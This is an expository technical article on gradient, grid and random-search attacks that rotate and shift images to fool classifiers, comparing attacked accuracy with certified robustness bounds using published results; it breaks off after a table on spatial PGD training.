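# Gradient attacks on image rotations and translations, and what their failure means for certifying robustness

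## Rotation and translation attacks and how robustness is measured

A rotation and translation attack is an attempt to make an image classifier mislabel a picture by rotating the picture slightly and shifting it by a few pixels. An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture a label such as "pig" or "airliner". The network receives the picture as a grid of numbers, one brightness value for each pixel and colour channel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. It computes a score for every possible label and returns the label with the highest score.

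The loss is a single number that measures how badly the scores fit the correct label. Most classifiers use cross-entropy, which converts the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. This loss is close to zero when the network is confident and correct, and it grows without limit as the probability of the correct class approaches zero. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that can be varied. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases.

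Engineers train a network by using the gradient to adjust its weights (its internal numbers) so that the loss falls. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient to change the picture so that the loss rises. In *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) show a photograph of a pig that a network labels an airliner because of added noise too faint for the eye to notice.

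Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies the attacks that produce these examples as evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters the inputs to a trained model. It credits two research teams with independently discovering in 2013 how to construct adversarial examples with gradients. The changes to an input need not be deliberate, since a camera on a banking aircraft also produces rotated pictures. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "attack" for brevity and notes that nothing in its treatment requires intent.

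### Pixel changes, rotations and shifts

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) defines an adversarial example as an altered picture that looks similar to the original but gets a different label from the classifier. Nobody has a formula for what looks similar to a human, so researchers use a stand-in. They subtract one picture from the other, pixel by pixel, measure the size of the difference with a norm, and accept the altered picture if that size stays within a cap ε. Such a change is called a pixel-norm perturbation. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains that under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel may change by more than ε. A cap of 8/255, for example, is about 3 per cent of the brightness range. The ℓ2 norm caps the Euclidean length of the whole difference, so a few pixels may change a good deal if the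 rest hardly change.

Two pictures that are close enough in ℓ∞ distance look alike, but a small shift can produce a large distance between pictures that also look alike. If a black square on a white background moves one pixel to the right, hardly anyone would notice. Yet pixels along two edges of the square switch between black and white, a change of 255/255 where the cap allows 8/255. An ℓ∞ cap large enough to allow this shift would also allow replacing the picture with any other. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Certified geometric robustness* that norm-based perturbations change the intensity of pixels that stay in place, while geometric transformations move pixel values and interpolate between them.

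Three numbers, the transformation parameters, fix a rotation and a shift. They are the angle θ, the horizontal shift δu and the vertical shift δv. Engstrom and colleagues measure positions from the centre of the image, rotate first and shift afterwards, so that the pixel at (u, v) moves to (u′, v′):

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

Under a rotation of 30° followed by a horizontal shift of 3, a pixel at (10, 0) moves to (11.66, 5). Shifting first would move it to (11.26, 6.5), so the order matters. Because 11.66 is not a position on the pixel grid, software usually works backwards. For each pixel of the new image, it applies the inverse formula to find the corresponding point in the original. If that point falls between pixels, the software takes a weighted average of the four neighbours, which is called bilinear interpolation. Some points fall outside the original,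 which leaves empty space in the new image. Engstrom and colleagues, and later Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, fill this space with black pixels in their main set-up.

Both groups allow rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to roughly a tenth of the image size in each direction. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs 32 pixels square, the shift limit is 3 pixels. For ImageNet, a much larger collection, Engstrom and colleagues use images 299 pixels square and limit shifts to 24 pixels.

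Write T(x; δu, δv, θ) for the transformed version of a picture x, y for its correct label and L for the loss. The spatial attacker's problem is then to

maximise L(T(x; δu, δv, θ), y) over all allowed δu, δv and θ.

The pixel-norm attacker has a problem of the same form, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, call the inner maximisation:

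maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ in the allowed set.

Here δ has one entry for every pixel and colour channel, or 3,072 entries for a CIFAR-10 picture and 268,203 for an ImageNet picture of the size above. The spatial attacker chooses three numbers, whatever the size of the picture. Searching over three numbers seems as if it should be much easier than searching over thousands.

In both problems, the loss is a stand-in for the attacker's actual goal, a wrong label. Attacks use the loss because a label either changes or does not, which gives no gradient to follow. But the loss can rise a long way while the label stays correct. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) therefore checks the label first when picking the worst of several transformations. It ranks any transformation that causes a misclassification as worse than one that does not, and uses the loss only to break ties.

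### Three ways to search

A first-order attack is a search that follows the gradient. The standard version is projected gradient descent (PGD), a name that comes from minimisation, although attackers use it to climb. On pixels it runs as follows. Start from the original picture or from a random point close to it. Compute the slope of the loss with respect to every pixel. Move every pixel by a small step α, up or down according to the sign of its slope. If a pixel has now strayed more than ε from its original value, set it back to the limit. Then repeat. With Π for the return to the allowed set, one round is

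x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ].

An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε and stops there.

Spatial PGD runs the same kind of loop on the transformation parameters. The attacker draws a random angle and shift, transforms the picture, computes the loss, and backpropagates through the network and the transformation to get the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, δu and δv. After each step, the attacker moves any parameter that has left its range back to the edge. Engstrom and colleagues take 200 steps, with a step size of one hundredth of the parameter's range. These gradients exist because Engstrom and colleagues transform the pictures with the method from *Spatial Transformer Networks* (Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues, 2015), whose sampling step passes gradients back to the parameters. If shifts come only in whole pixels, the loss can't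 be differentiated with respect to them, so *TSS* (2020), a paper on provable robustness to image transformations, leaves out PGD for translations.

Gradient ascent may not find the perturbation that maximizes the loss. For a single image, the loss as a function of the perturbation can have several peaks, and the gradient points up whichever one the search started on. Engstrom and colleagues state that the method doesn't guarantee a global maximum for their problem, and they can only hope that a local maximum is nearly as high.

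Grid search tries every combination of a fixed list of values for each parameter, without using gradients. Engstrom and colleagues use 5 equally spaced values for each shift and 31 for the angle, which gives 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 transformed copies of every picture. On CIFAR-10, the angles are then 2° apart and the shifts 1.5 pixels apart. This is feasible with three parameters but not with individual pixels, because even three candidate values per pixel in a 28 × 28 greyscale picture would give 3^784 combinations, a number with 375 digits.

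A worst-of-k attack draws k transformations at random from the allowed range and keeps the most damaging one. With k = 1, this is an ordinary random test. As k grows, the samples cover the range more densely and the attack becomes more like a grid search. Engstrom and colleagues mostly use k = 10.

Computing a gradient requires knowledge of the network's architecture and weights, which NIST calls white-box access. Grid search and worst-of-k require only the outputs for inputs the attacker chooses, which a customer of a cloud service can get. If the service returns scores, the attacker can compute the loss and rank the transformations by it. If it returns only labels, the attacker can still see which transformations produce a wrong one, which is enough to count failures. The amount of computation also differs. Each gradient step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network,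 so 200 steps take about 400 passes per picture, compared with 775 forward passes for the grid and 10 for worst-of-10.

### What an attack can establish, and what a proof can

An attack targets one image at a time, but a classifier's robustness is usually reported over a whole test set. True robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. Brau and colleagues define it, for perturbations up to a given size, as the probability that an input is both correctly classified and robust. They require both conditions because a classifier can give the same wrong label to an image and to every perturbed version of it.

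For rotations, Cohen and colleagues state the condition for every angle in an interval, which contains infinitely many angles. Finding correct labels at a thousand of them therefore doesn't prove that the condition holds, though a single wrong label, say at 7°, would disprove it. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random trials have slightly less than a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing the fault.

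Attacked accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly after a given attack. It counts every robust image, plus any fragile image that the attack failed to break, so it is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that a stronger attack causes more misclassifications, which lowers the reported accuracy and tightens the bound. Grid search also gives only an upper bound, because an image that fails only between 6.5° and 7.5° will pass a grid that tests 6° and 8° but nothing in between. Engstrom and colleagues treat the grid figure as the ground truth, which is a sensible working assumption.

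A proof gives a lower bound on the true figure. A verifier is a program that takes a classifier, a picture and a set of allowed perturbations, and tries to prove that none of them produces a wrong label. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, requires by definition that a verifier return "not verified" whenever a damaging perturbation exists. This makes the guarantee sound, meaning that no allowed perturbation violates it, including those that nobody tested. A result of "not verified" may mean that the picture is fragile, or that the method of proof is too loose to certify a robust picture. Some verifiers can always tell which is the case, but the problem they solve is NP-complete for common types of network, and they do not scale to networks of ordinary size. Much of the work on verification therefore accepts some looseness in order to run faster.

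Certified accuracy, the share of images for which somebody has proved correctness under every allowed perturbation, can for this reason only understate the truth. It also depends on two things at once, the robustness of the classifier and the tightness of the verifier, a caveat that *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) puts first among the drawbacks of the measure. Together the bounds give

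certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy.

The inequality holds only if all three figures refer to the same classifier, the same test images and the same allowed set. A certificate for rotations alone places no limit on what an attacker can do with rotations and shifts together. Some proofs hold only with a stated probability, such as 99.9 per cent, so the left-hand inequality has a small chance of being wrong. Papers on certified training often print an attacked figure beside the certified one, as in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026). *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) uses this comparison to check the proofs, because an attacked figure below the certified one would expose a mistake somewhere.

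Suppose, to take an invented case, that a test set holds ten pictures.

| Pictures | True behaviour of the classifier | Proof of robustness | Spatial PGD | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Correct under every allowed transformation | Yes | No failure | No failure |
| 4, 5 | Correct under every allowed transformation | No, method too loose | No failure | No failure |
| 6 | Wrong only in a narrow band between grid points | No | Failure | No failure |
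| 7, 8 | Wrong at several grid points | No | No failure | Failure |
| 9 | Wrong over a wide range of angles | No | Failure | Failure |
| 10 | Wrong even without a transformation | No | Already wrong | Already wrong |

True robust accuracy here is 50 per cent and certified accuracy is 30 per cent. Attacked accuracy is 70 per cent under spatial PGD and 60 per cent under grid search. An evaluator can pool the two attacks and count a picture as not robust if either one finds a failure, which gives 50 per cent. This equals the true robust accuracy, but the evaluator cannot know that, because the attacks and proofs together show only that the true figure is between 30 and 50 per cent. Confirming it would take a tighter proof for pictures 4 and 5. Someone who ran only spatial PGD, with no proof, would know only that the true figure is at most 70 per cent, and might well report 70 per cent as the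 classifier's robustness.

The error in that report would come from pictures 7 and 8, which are fragile but which the gradient search missed. Attacked accuracy under a gradient attack is a fair estimate of true robust accuracy if such pictures are rare, but it can be far too high if they are common. The same risk arises outside image classification. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) runs gradient attacks on the rotation angle of camera images from which software estimates an aircraft's position on its approach to a runway. How close does a gradient attack bring the upper bound to true robust accuracy, and is it as close for three transformation parameters as for thousands of pixels?

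## Why gradient search comes close to the worst case for pixel changes

When the attacker can change every pixel a little, PGD usually finds most of the images on which the classifier can fail. Accuracy under PGD is then often within about two percentage points of true robust accuracy. This is partly because the gradient gives the attacker a separate slope for every pixel, and thousands of small changes in the right direction add up. The other reason, known from observation, is that the loss of trained networks has many peaks of similar height.

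### PGD on pixels, step by step

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues cap each change at 8 on the 0–255 brightness scale and take seven steps of size 2. An entry of the picture with brightness 100 can therefore end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Suppose a random start puts it at 103. If the loss rises with this entry, the first step moves it to 105 and the next to 107. A third step would take it to 109, so the attack sets it back to 108. The other 3,071 entries move at the same time, each according to its own slope. Their changes may flip the sign of the first entry's slope, and that entry then reverses direction. Seven steps can move an entry 14 levels, nearly the full width of its range.

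Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, explain why the attack ignores the size of each slope. PGD moves in the direction that raises the loss most for a given step size, and this direction depends on the norm. Under an ℓ∞ cap, each pixel has its own limit, so the attacker gains nothing by changing a pixel less when its slope is gentle. Under an ℓ2 cap, all pixels share one limit, and the best step is proportional to the gradient. Under an ℓ1 cap, which limits the sum of the sizes of all the changes, the best step changes only the steepest pixel.

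The slopes are accurate only near the point where the attacker computes them, so repeating the step helps. Mądry and colleagues measured this on networks trained on PGD's adversarial examples instead of the original pictures, a method called adversarial training. Their CIFAR-10 network labels 87.3 per cent of unaltered test pictures correctly. Accuracy falls to 56.1 per cent under the one-step fast gradient sign method, 50.0 per cent under seven steps of PGD and 45.8 per cent under twenty.

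More steps do not always help, because a search with a fixed step size can return to a combination of pixel values it has already visited and then repeat the same loop. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* detects such cycles, so the attacker can stop or spend the remaining steps on a new random start.

### The advantage of many pixels

For a small change δ, the loss is roughly linear. With gᵢ for the slope of entry i and d for the number of entries,

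L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d.

To make this sum as large as possible under a cap of ε per pixel, the attacker sets every δᵢ to +ε or −ε, whichever matches the sign of gᵢ. Suppose that all the slopes have the same size g. Each term then adds ε·g, and the loss rises by

d · ε · g.

An attacker who ignores the gradient and tosses a coin for each sign gets d terms, each equally likely to be +ε·g or −ε·g. They average zero. Each has a variance of ε²g², and the variances of independent terms add up, so the typical size of the sum (its standard deviation) is

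√d · ε · g.

The aligned change therefore affects the loss √d times as much as a typical random change, or about 55 times as much for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 entries. For example, if ε is 8/255 and g is 0.05, the aligned change raises the loss by 4.8, while a typical random change moves it by 0.09. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, the aligned change divides that probability by about 124, while a random change that raises the loss by 0.09 divides it by 1.09.

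Drawing more random changes barely narrows this gap. A random change must have three quarters of its signs right to achieve even half of the maximum rise, and by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, the chance of this is below 1 in 10^166. The gradient does not have to be very accurate, however. If only 60 per cent of its signs are right, the loss still rises by a fifth of the maximum, which is 11 times the rise from a typical random change.

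Real slopes differ in size, which reduces the advantage under an ℓ∞ cap to the sum of the absolute slopes divided by the Euclidean length of the gradient. This factor equals √d if all slopes are equally large and falls to 1 if only one pixel matters. It also depends on how many numbers the attacker can vary, so the advantage is small when there are only three.

### Many starts, similar peaks

The linear calculation explains why following the gradient beats random guessing, but not why the search should end near the highest loss in the allowed set. Because the loss is not concave, the search can stop at a spurious local maximum, where the loss is well below that highest value.

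Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each run continued until the loss levelled off. For each picture, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

The runs reached more than one peak of the loss. Their end points were about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, and the directions to them from the original picture were nearly at right angles to each other. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. So the allowed set contains many separate peaks, and it makes little difference which one the attacker reaches.

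This is good evidence about the peaks that PGD reaches, but weaker evidence about those it misses. A higher peak reached from one start in a thousand would have turned up about a hundred times in 100,000 runs. One reached from only one start in a million would probably have gone unnoticed. Such a peak would not need to be narrow, because even a region that spans 99 per cent of the allowed range in each of 3,072 directions fills only about 4 parts in 10^14 of the allowed set. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated higher maxima may exist, but conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will find much better ones than PGD does. On that basis, they call PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of how PGD behaves as an evaluation tool, still presents this argument as the case for using it.

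### Checks against exact solvers

Restarts compare PGD only with itself. An independent check needs a method that finds the true worst case, and for small networks such methods exist. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, turned the attacker's problem into a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. This is possible because the networks consist of linear operations and ReLUs, units that output y = max(z, 0) for an input z. If z is known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number u, the constraints for one unit are

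y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ z − l·(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. A solver searches the combinations of zeros and ones, discarding large groups of them at once. Given enough time, it returns either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists.

For four MNIST networks of the same design, each trained to withstand a different cap on pixel changes, the solver determined whether any allowed change would make the network mislabel each test picture. The table converts the published error rates into accuracies. Some pictures are labeled correctly at first but would be mislabeled after an allowed change. The last column gives the share of these pictures for which PGD found no such change.

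| Cap per pixel (scale 0 to 1) | Accuracy without attack | Attacked accuracy, PGD | True robust accuracy | Share missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 43% |

PGD overstates robustness by about a quarter of a percentage point at a cap of 0.1 and by almost ten points at 0.4. Caps as large as 0.4 are unusual outside MNIST, and with any cap above 0.5 an attacker could turn every picture a uniform grey. On CIFAR-10 with a cap of 8/255, about 0.03, Tjeng and colleagues found that a network with over 100,000 ReLUs had 23.5 per cent accuracy under PGD. The solver ran out of time on a few pictures, so the true figure is known only to lie between 22.4 and 22.7 per cent.

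PGD misses adversarial examples mostly on pictures where the nearest one is only just inside the cap. Tjeng and colleagues explain that when a small change is enough to fool the network, the climb usually reaches a wrong label from a large share of the starting points in the allowed set, but when the attacker needs almost the whole cap, it does so from only a small share. They point out that someone could train a network so that its adversarial examples lie just within the cap, which would make it look robust to PGD when it is not.

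In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) looked for the smallest change that produces a particular wrong label. They first ran the Carlini–Wagner gradient attack, then used the verifier Reluplex to narrow down the true minimum by binary search. Their MNIST network was tiny, with fewer than 100 hidden units, and they tested ten pictures with nine wrong labels each. Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases on an ordinary network and 81 on an adversarially trained one. In both sets of finished cases, the true minimum was on average 11.6 per cent below what the gradient attack had found.

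An error of that size changes the result for an image only if its true minimum is slightly below the cap, which fits the pattern of PGD's misses. But in some cases the true minimum was 30 or 40 per cent smaller than the one the search found. In these cases, the gradient initially led away from the best solution. A small step towards the known optimum was enough to start the search in the right direction, but random steps before the descent helped little. This weakens the evidence from restarts, since many random starts can lead to similar results and all miss the same better solution.

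A more recent comparison, in *E-Globe* (2026), looks worse for PGD. The paper presents a new verifier and compares its search with PGD on 100 CIFAR-10 cases at caps of 0.01 and 0.03. PGD found an adversarial example in 0.002 seconds on average, but its estimates of the worst-case value were often more than 0.2 from the optimum, compared with less than 0.005 for the new search. This error matters for measuring how badly the network can fail, but less for attacked accuracy, which depends only on whether the label is wrong.

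For networks too large to solve exactly, researchers can compare an attack's result with a certified bound. The gap between the two is an upper limit on the attack's error. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) makes this comparison with PGD for ℓ2 changes on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks of several sizes, and its tighter proofs considerably narrow the gap.

### When the gradient misleads

All of this assumes that the gradients carry useful information. In gradient masking, a network's gradients don't lead the attacker to damaging inputs, even though such inputs exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe several causes. A defence may include an operation with no usable derivative, add randomness at test time, or run a computation so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes. They found that seven of the nine defences they examined from ICLR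 2018, a leading machine learning conference, relied on effects of this kind.

The scale of the scores alone can also cause masking. Suppose the correct label leads every other label by 20 points. Each of the other labels then has a probability of about 2 in a billion, which is still enough to give each slope a sign. If all the scores are multiplied by 10, the network makes the same decisions, but these probabilities fall to about 10^−87, which single precision rounds to zero. Every slope of the cross-entropy loss is then zero, and PGD stays where it started. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a CIFAR-10 network with nearly this problem. A gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss left its accuracy at 79.7 per cent, while the same attack with a loss that does not depend on the scale reduced it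 to 41.2 per cent.

Tramèr and Boneh studied a network that was not designed to hide its gradients. They trained it on MNIST using PGD examples with an ℓ∞ cap of 0.3, then attacked it with perturbations under an ℓ2 cap of 2. Its accuracy was 78.1 per cent under PGD but 14.0 per cent under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's decisions and no gradients.

The cause was in the first layer, where training had produced filters that respond only to pixels brighter than about 0.3 or 0.7. Most pixels in an MNIST picture are black, with a value of 0. Brightening one of them has no effect on these filters until it passes 0.3, so their slopes at the start are zero. An attacker with an ℓ∞ cap of 0.3 can't push a black pixel past the threshold, and within that cap the loss is flat but smooth. An ℓ2 cap of 2 lets the attacker turn four black pixels fully white, which would activate the filters,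 but the gradient doesn't show which pixels to choose. When Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss, it looked like a flight of steps. The same network can therefore have useful gradients for one set of allowed changes and useless ones for another, so PGD's reliability depends on both the network and the allowed changes.

Gradient attacks are relatively weak on MNIST, even under the ℓ∞ cap. Croce and Hein ran Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's scores but no gradients, on nine MNIST networks at a cap of 0.3. On all nine, it was at least as strong as every gradient attack they tried. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, report a wider gap at 0.4, where their standard network had an error rate of 8.6 per cent under PGD and 19.6 per cent under Square Attack. On CIFAR-10, with a cap of 8/255, PGD was the stronger attack. One of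 their networks had an error rate of 55.0 per cent under PGD and 50.6 per cent under Square Attack.

Liu and colleagues mainly study a different landscape, the loss as a function of the network's weights during adversarial training. They show that it becomes rougher as the cap grows, because a tiny change in the weights can move the worst-case perturbation to a quite different place. This doesn't directly show that the attacker's own landscape is rough, but it is what one would expect if that landscape had several peaks of nearly equal height for each picture, so that a slight change in the weights changes which one is highest.

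### Ensembles and current practice

Because each attack can miss changes that another would find, Croce and Hein combined four into AutoAttack, which counts a picture as broken if any of the four succeeds. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that starts with large steps. When progress stalls, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. One version maximizes the cross-entropy loss, and the other maximizes a loss that divides the correct label's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so that rescaling the scores makes no difference. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and the fourth, Square Attack, covers cases where gradients are useless.

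AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 networks from published defences. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. The worst failure of a single component attack was on a network that kept 89.5 per cent accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0 per cent under the full ensemble.

With plain adversarial training, gradient search alone comes much closer to matching the full AutoAttack ensemble. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 44.8 per cent under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 44.0 per cent under the full ensemble. For one MNIST network, a proof showed that at least 93.32 per cent of test pictures were robust. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96 per cent, so the true figure lies between those two values, and the 95.32 per cent found by Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was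 at most two percentage points too high.

AutoAttack remains a standard test of robustness. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) uses it to evaluate a new defence and draws its comparisons from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. But an attack's strength can depend on details that have little to do with the loss landscape. *Stop Walking in Circles!* finds that Auto-PGD, with its settings unchanged, is often weaker than plain PGD on newer network designs, and that random restarts lower the measured accuracy only slightly. *AttackBench* (2024), which scores gradient attacks by how close they come to the best known solution within a fixed number of queries, traces some poor results to bugs in the attacks' code. There is also no dependable test for gradient masking. Researchers often check for five warning signs, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient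 Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that a defence can mask its gradients without showing any of these signs.

The evidence that PGD comes close to the worst case is empirical, and a general proof is unlikely. Exact verification is NP-complete, so a fast attack that always found an adversarial example when one existed would prove that P equals NP, which few computer scientists believe. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) therefore defines an "evaluation worst case", the worst input that a fixed search procedure finds, and limits its claims to that. PGD's closeness to the worst case is well supported for small caps on the change to each pixel and for networks whose gradients are not masked. All of this evidence comes from attackers who can adjust hundreds or thousands of pixels at once, and it gives no reason to expect the same when they can adjust only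 an angle and a shift.

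## Gradient search compared with grid and random search

When an attacker can choose only an angle and a shift, gradient search misses most of the failures that grid search finds. In published comparisons, it usually does worse than ten random guesses. Engstrom et al. and Yang et al. made these comparisons on image classifiers, and Theau and Ducoffe on software that estimates an aircraft's position from a camera image.

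### Three searches on the same classifiers

Engstrom and colleagues tested a small convolutional network (one that passes small filters over the whole picture) on MNIST, and ResNets, a common type of deeper convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They attacked each network with 200 steps of spatial PGD, with worst-of-10 and with the 775-point grid, always allowing rotations of up to 30° and shifts of about a tenth of the image size. They repeated the attacks on networks of the same design trained on PGD's pixel-norm adversarial examples or on randomly rotated and shifted pictures. The table gives the percentage of test pictures each network still labelled correctly.

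| Network and training | No attack | One random transformation | Spatial PGD | Worst-of-10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.31 | 94.23 | 79.84 | 73.32 | 26.02 |
| MNIST, pixel-norm examples | 98.65 | 88.02 | 81.23 | 51.18 | 1.20 |
| MNIST, random transformations | 99.53 | 99.35 | 98.78 | 98.33 | 95.79 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62 | 60.93 | 62.69 | 20.13 | 2.80 |
| CIFAR-10, pixel-norm examples | 80.21 | 58.33 | 33.24 | 19.38 | 6.02 |
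| CIFAR-10, random transformations | 90.02 | 90.92 | 85.92 | 79.92 | 58.90 |
| ImageNet, standard | 75.96 | 63.39 | 63.12 | 47.83 | 31.42 |
| ImageNet, random transformations | 65.96 | 68.60 | 66.05 | 50.62 | 32.90 |

Worst-of-10 was the stronger attack on all eight of these networks and on five more that Engstrom and colleagues tested. The standard CIFAR-10 network's true robust accuracy can't exceed the grid figure of 2.80 per cent, so relying on spatial PGD would overstate it by at least 59.9 percentage points. For the standard ImageNet network, the overstatement is at least 31.7 points.

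For pixel changes on MNIST, exact solvers showed that PGD missed between 11 and 43 per cent of the pictures that an attacker could break. For rotations and translations, the grid can be used in place of an exact solver to make a similar calculation. On the standard networks, spatial PGD missed roughly 67 per cent of the breakable pictures on CIFAR-10, 71 per cent on ImageNet and 73 per cent on MNIST. Worst-of-10 missed roughly 19, 37 and 65 per cent respectively. The true shares can only be higher, because the grid also misses some failures.

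A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a change that follows the gradient can move the loss about √3072, or 55, times as far as a typical random change. Rotation and translation together have only three parameters, which reduces this ratio to at most √3, or about 1.7, so the gradient has little advantage. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the rest of the failure to the shape of the loss, which has many low peaks and, on MNIST, large flat regions.

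Spatial PGD looks weaker still against the column for a single random transformation. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, 200 gradient steps left accuracy 1.8 points higher than one random draw did, and on the standard ImageNet network the two accuracies were almost the same. For the ImageNet network trained on random transformations, accuracy under spatial PGD was slightly higher than with no attack, so the unattacked accuracy gave a slightly tighter upper bound on robust accuracy. This can happen because the network had become better at classifying transformed images than the originals, and the attack did not include the original among its candidates.

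Training against pixel changes did not reliably help against rotations and shifts. On MNIST, it reduced accuracy under the grid-search attack from 26.02 to 1.20 per cent. Engstrom and colleagues also combined PGD on the pixels with a grid search over angle and shift, and found that the combined loss of accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses.

The same pattern had appeared two years before the paper's final version, in the 2017 workshop paper *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*. In it, Engstrom, Schmidt and colleagues attacked the MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues with 200 steps of spatial PGD and with a finer grid of 4,900 combinations, made up of shifts spaced one pixel apart and 100 angles. Accuracy on the standard network was 81.88 per cent under one random transformation, 63.78 per cent under spatial PGD and 0.01 per cent under the grid. On the adversarially trained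 network, accuracy was 73.61 per cent under spatial PGD and zero under the grid. On both networks, spatial PGD was clearly more effective than a single random transformation but remained far from the worst case.

### Rotations, shifts and padding

Rotations reduce accuracy more than shifts do. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 66.17 per cent under a grid search over shifts alone and 24.71 per cent under one over angles alone. On MNIST, combining the two was much more harmful than using either alone, with accuracy at 26.02 per cent for the full grid, compared with 89.80 per cent for shifts and 70.98 per cent for rotations.

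Some of this damage could occur because part of the object is missing, since a rotation pushes the corners of a picture out of the frame and a shift cuts off a strip along the edge. To check, Engstrom and colleagues put a wide black border around each picture before transforming it, so nothing left the frame, and trained new networks on the bordered pictures. The standard CIFAR-10 network then had 91.81 per cent accuracy without an attack, 25.51 per cent under worst-of-10 and 6.55 per cent under the grid. On ImageNet, accuracy under the grid was 15.38 per cent, about half of what it was without the border.

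Missing content therefore does not cause the fragility. However, the published black-border results do not include spatial PGD, so they don't show whether the border would have improved the gradient search.

Engstrom and colleagues also tried filling the empty areas with a mirror image of the picture instead of black. A network trained with one filling lost a good deal of accuracy when tested with the other. A network trained on a random mixture of the two roughly matched the better result in each case. Measured accuracy on rotated images therefore depends partly on how the evaluator fills the corners.

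### Spatial PGD as an attack and as a training method

Adversarial training searches for damaging inputs at every training step, so the speed of the search matters much more than in a one-off test. Engstrom and colleagues ruled out grid search, which could make training a hundred or a thousand times slower, and gradient search, which they had found too weak. They used worst-of-10, which made training about six times slower. On CIFAR-10, accuracy against grid search was 69.17 per cent after this training, compared with 58.90 per cent after training on random transformations. On ImageNet, it was 52.76 per cent, compared with 32.90 per cent.

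Engstrom and colleagues raised accuracy further by having the network label several slightly rotated and shifted copies of each test image and taking the most common label. With both methods, the best CIFAR-10 network reached 82 per cent accuracy under grid search and the best ImageNet network 56 per cent. The researchers conjectured that a more reliable way of finding the worst transformation would improve training further.

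Yang and colleagues used almost the same transformations and the same default grid, but they tried spatial PGD in both roles. As an attack it did badly. They tested it on networks trained on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. These are the averages for networks trained only on examples that spatial PGD had produced:

| Dataset | No attack | Spatial PGD | Grid |
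|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 96.06% | 95.46% | 87.29% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.83% | 89.87% | 69.74% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.87% | 65.56% | 37.87% |

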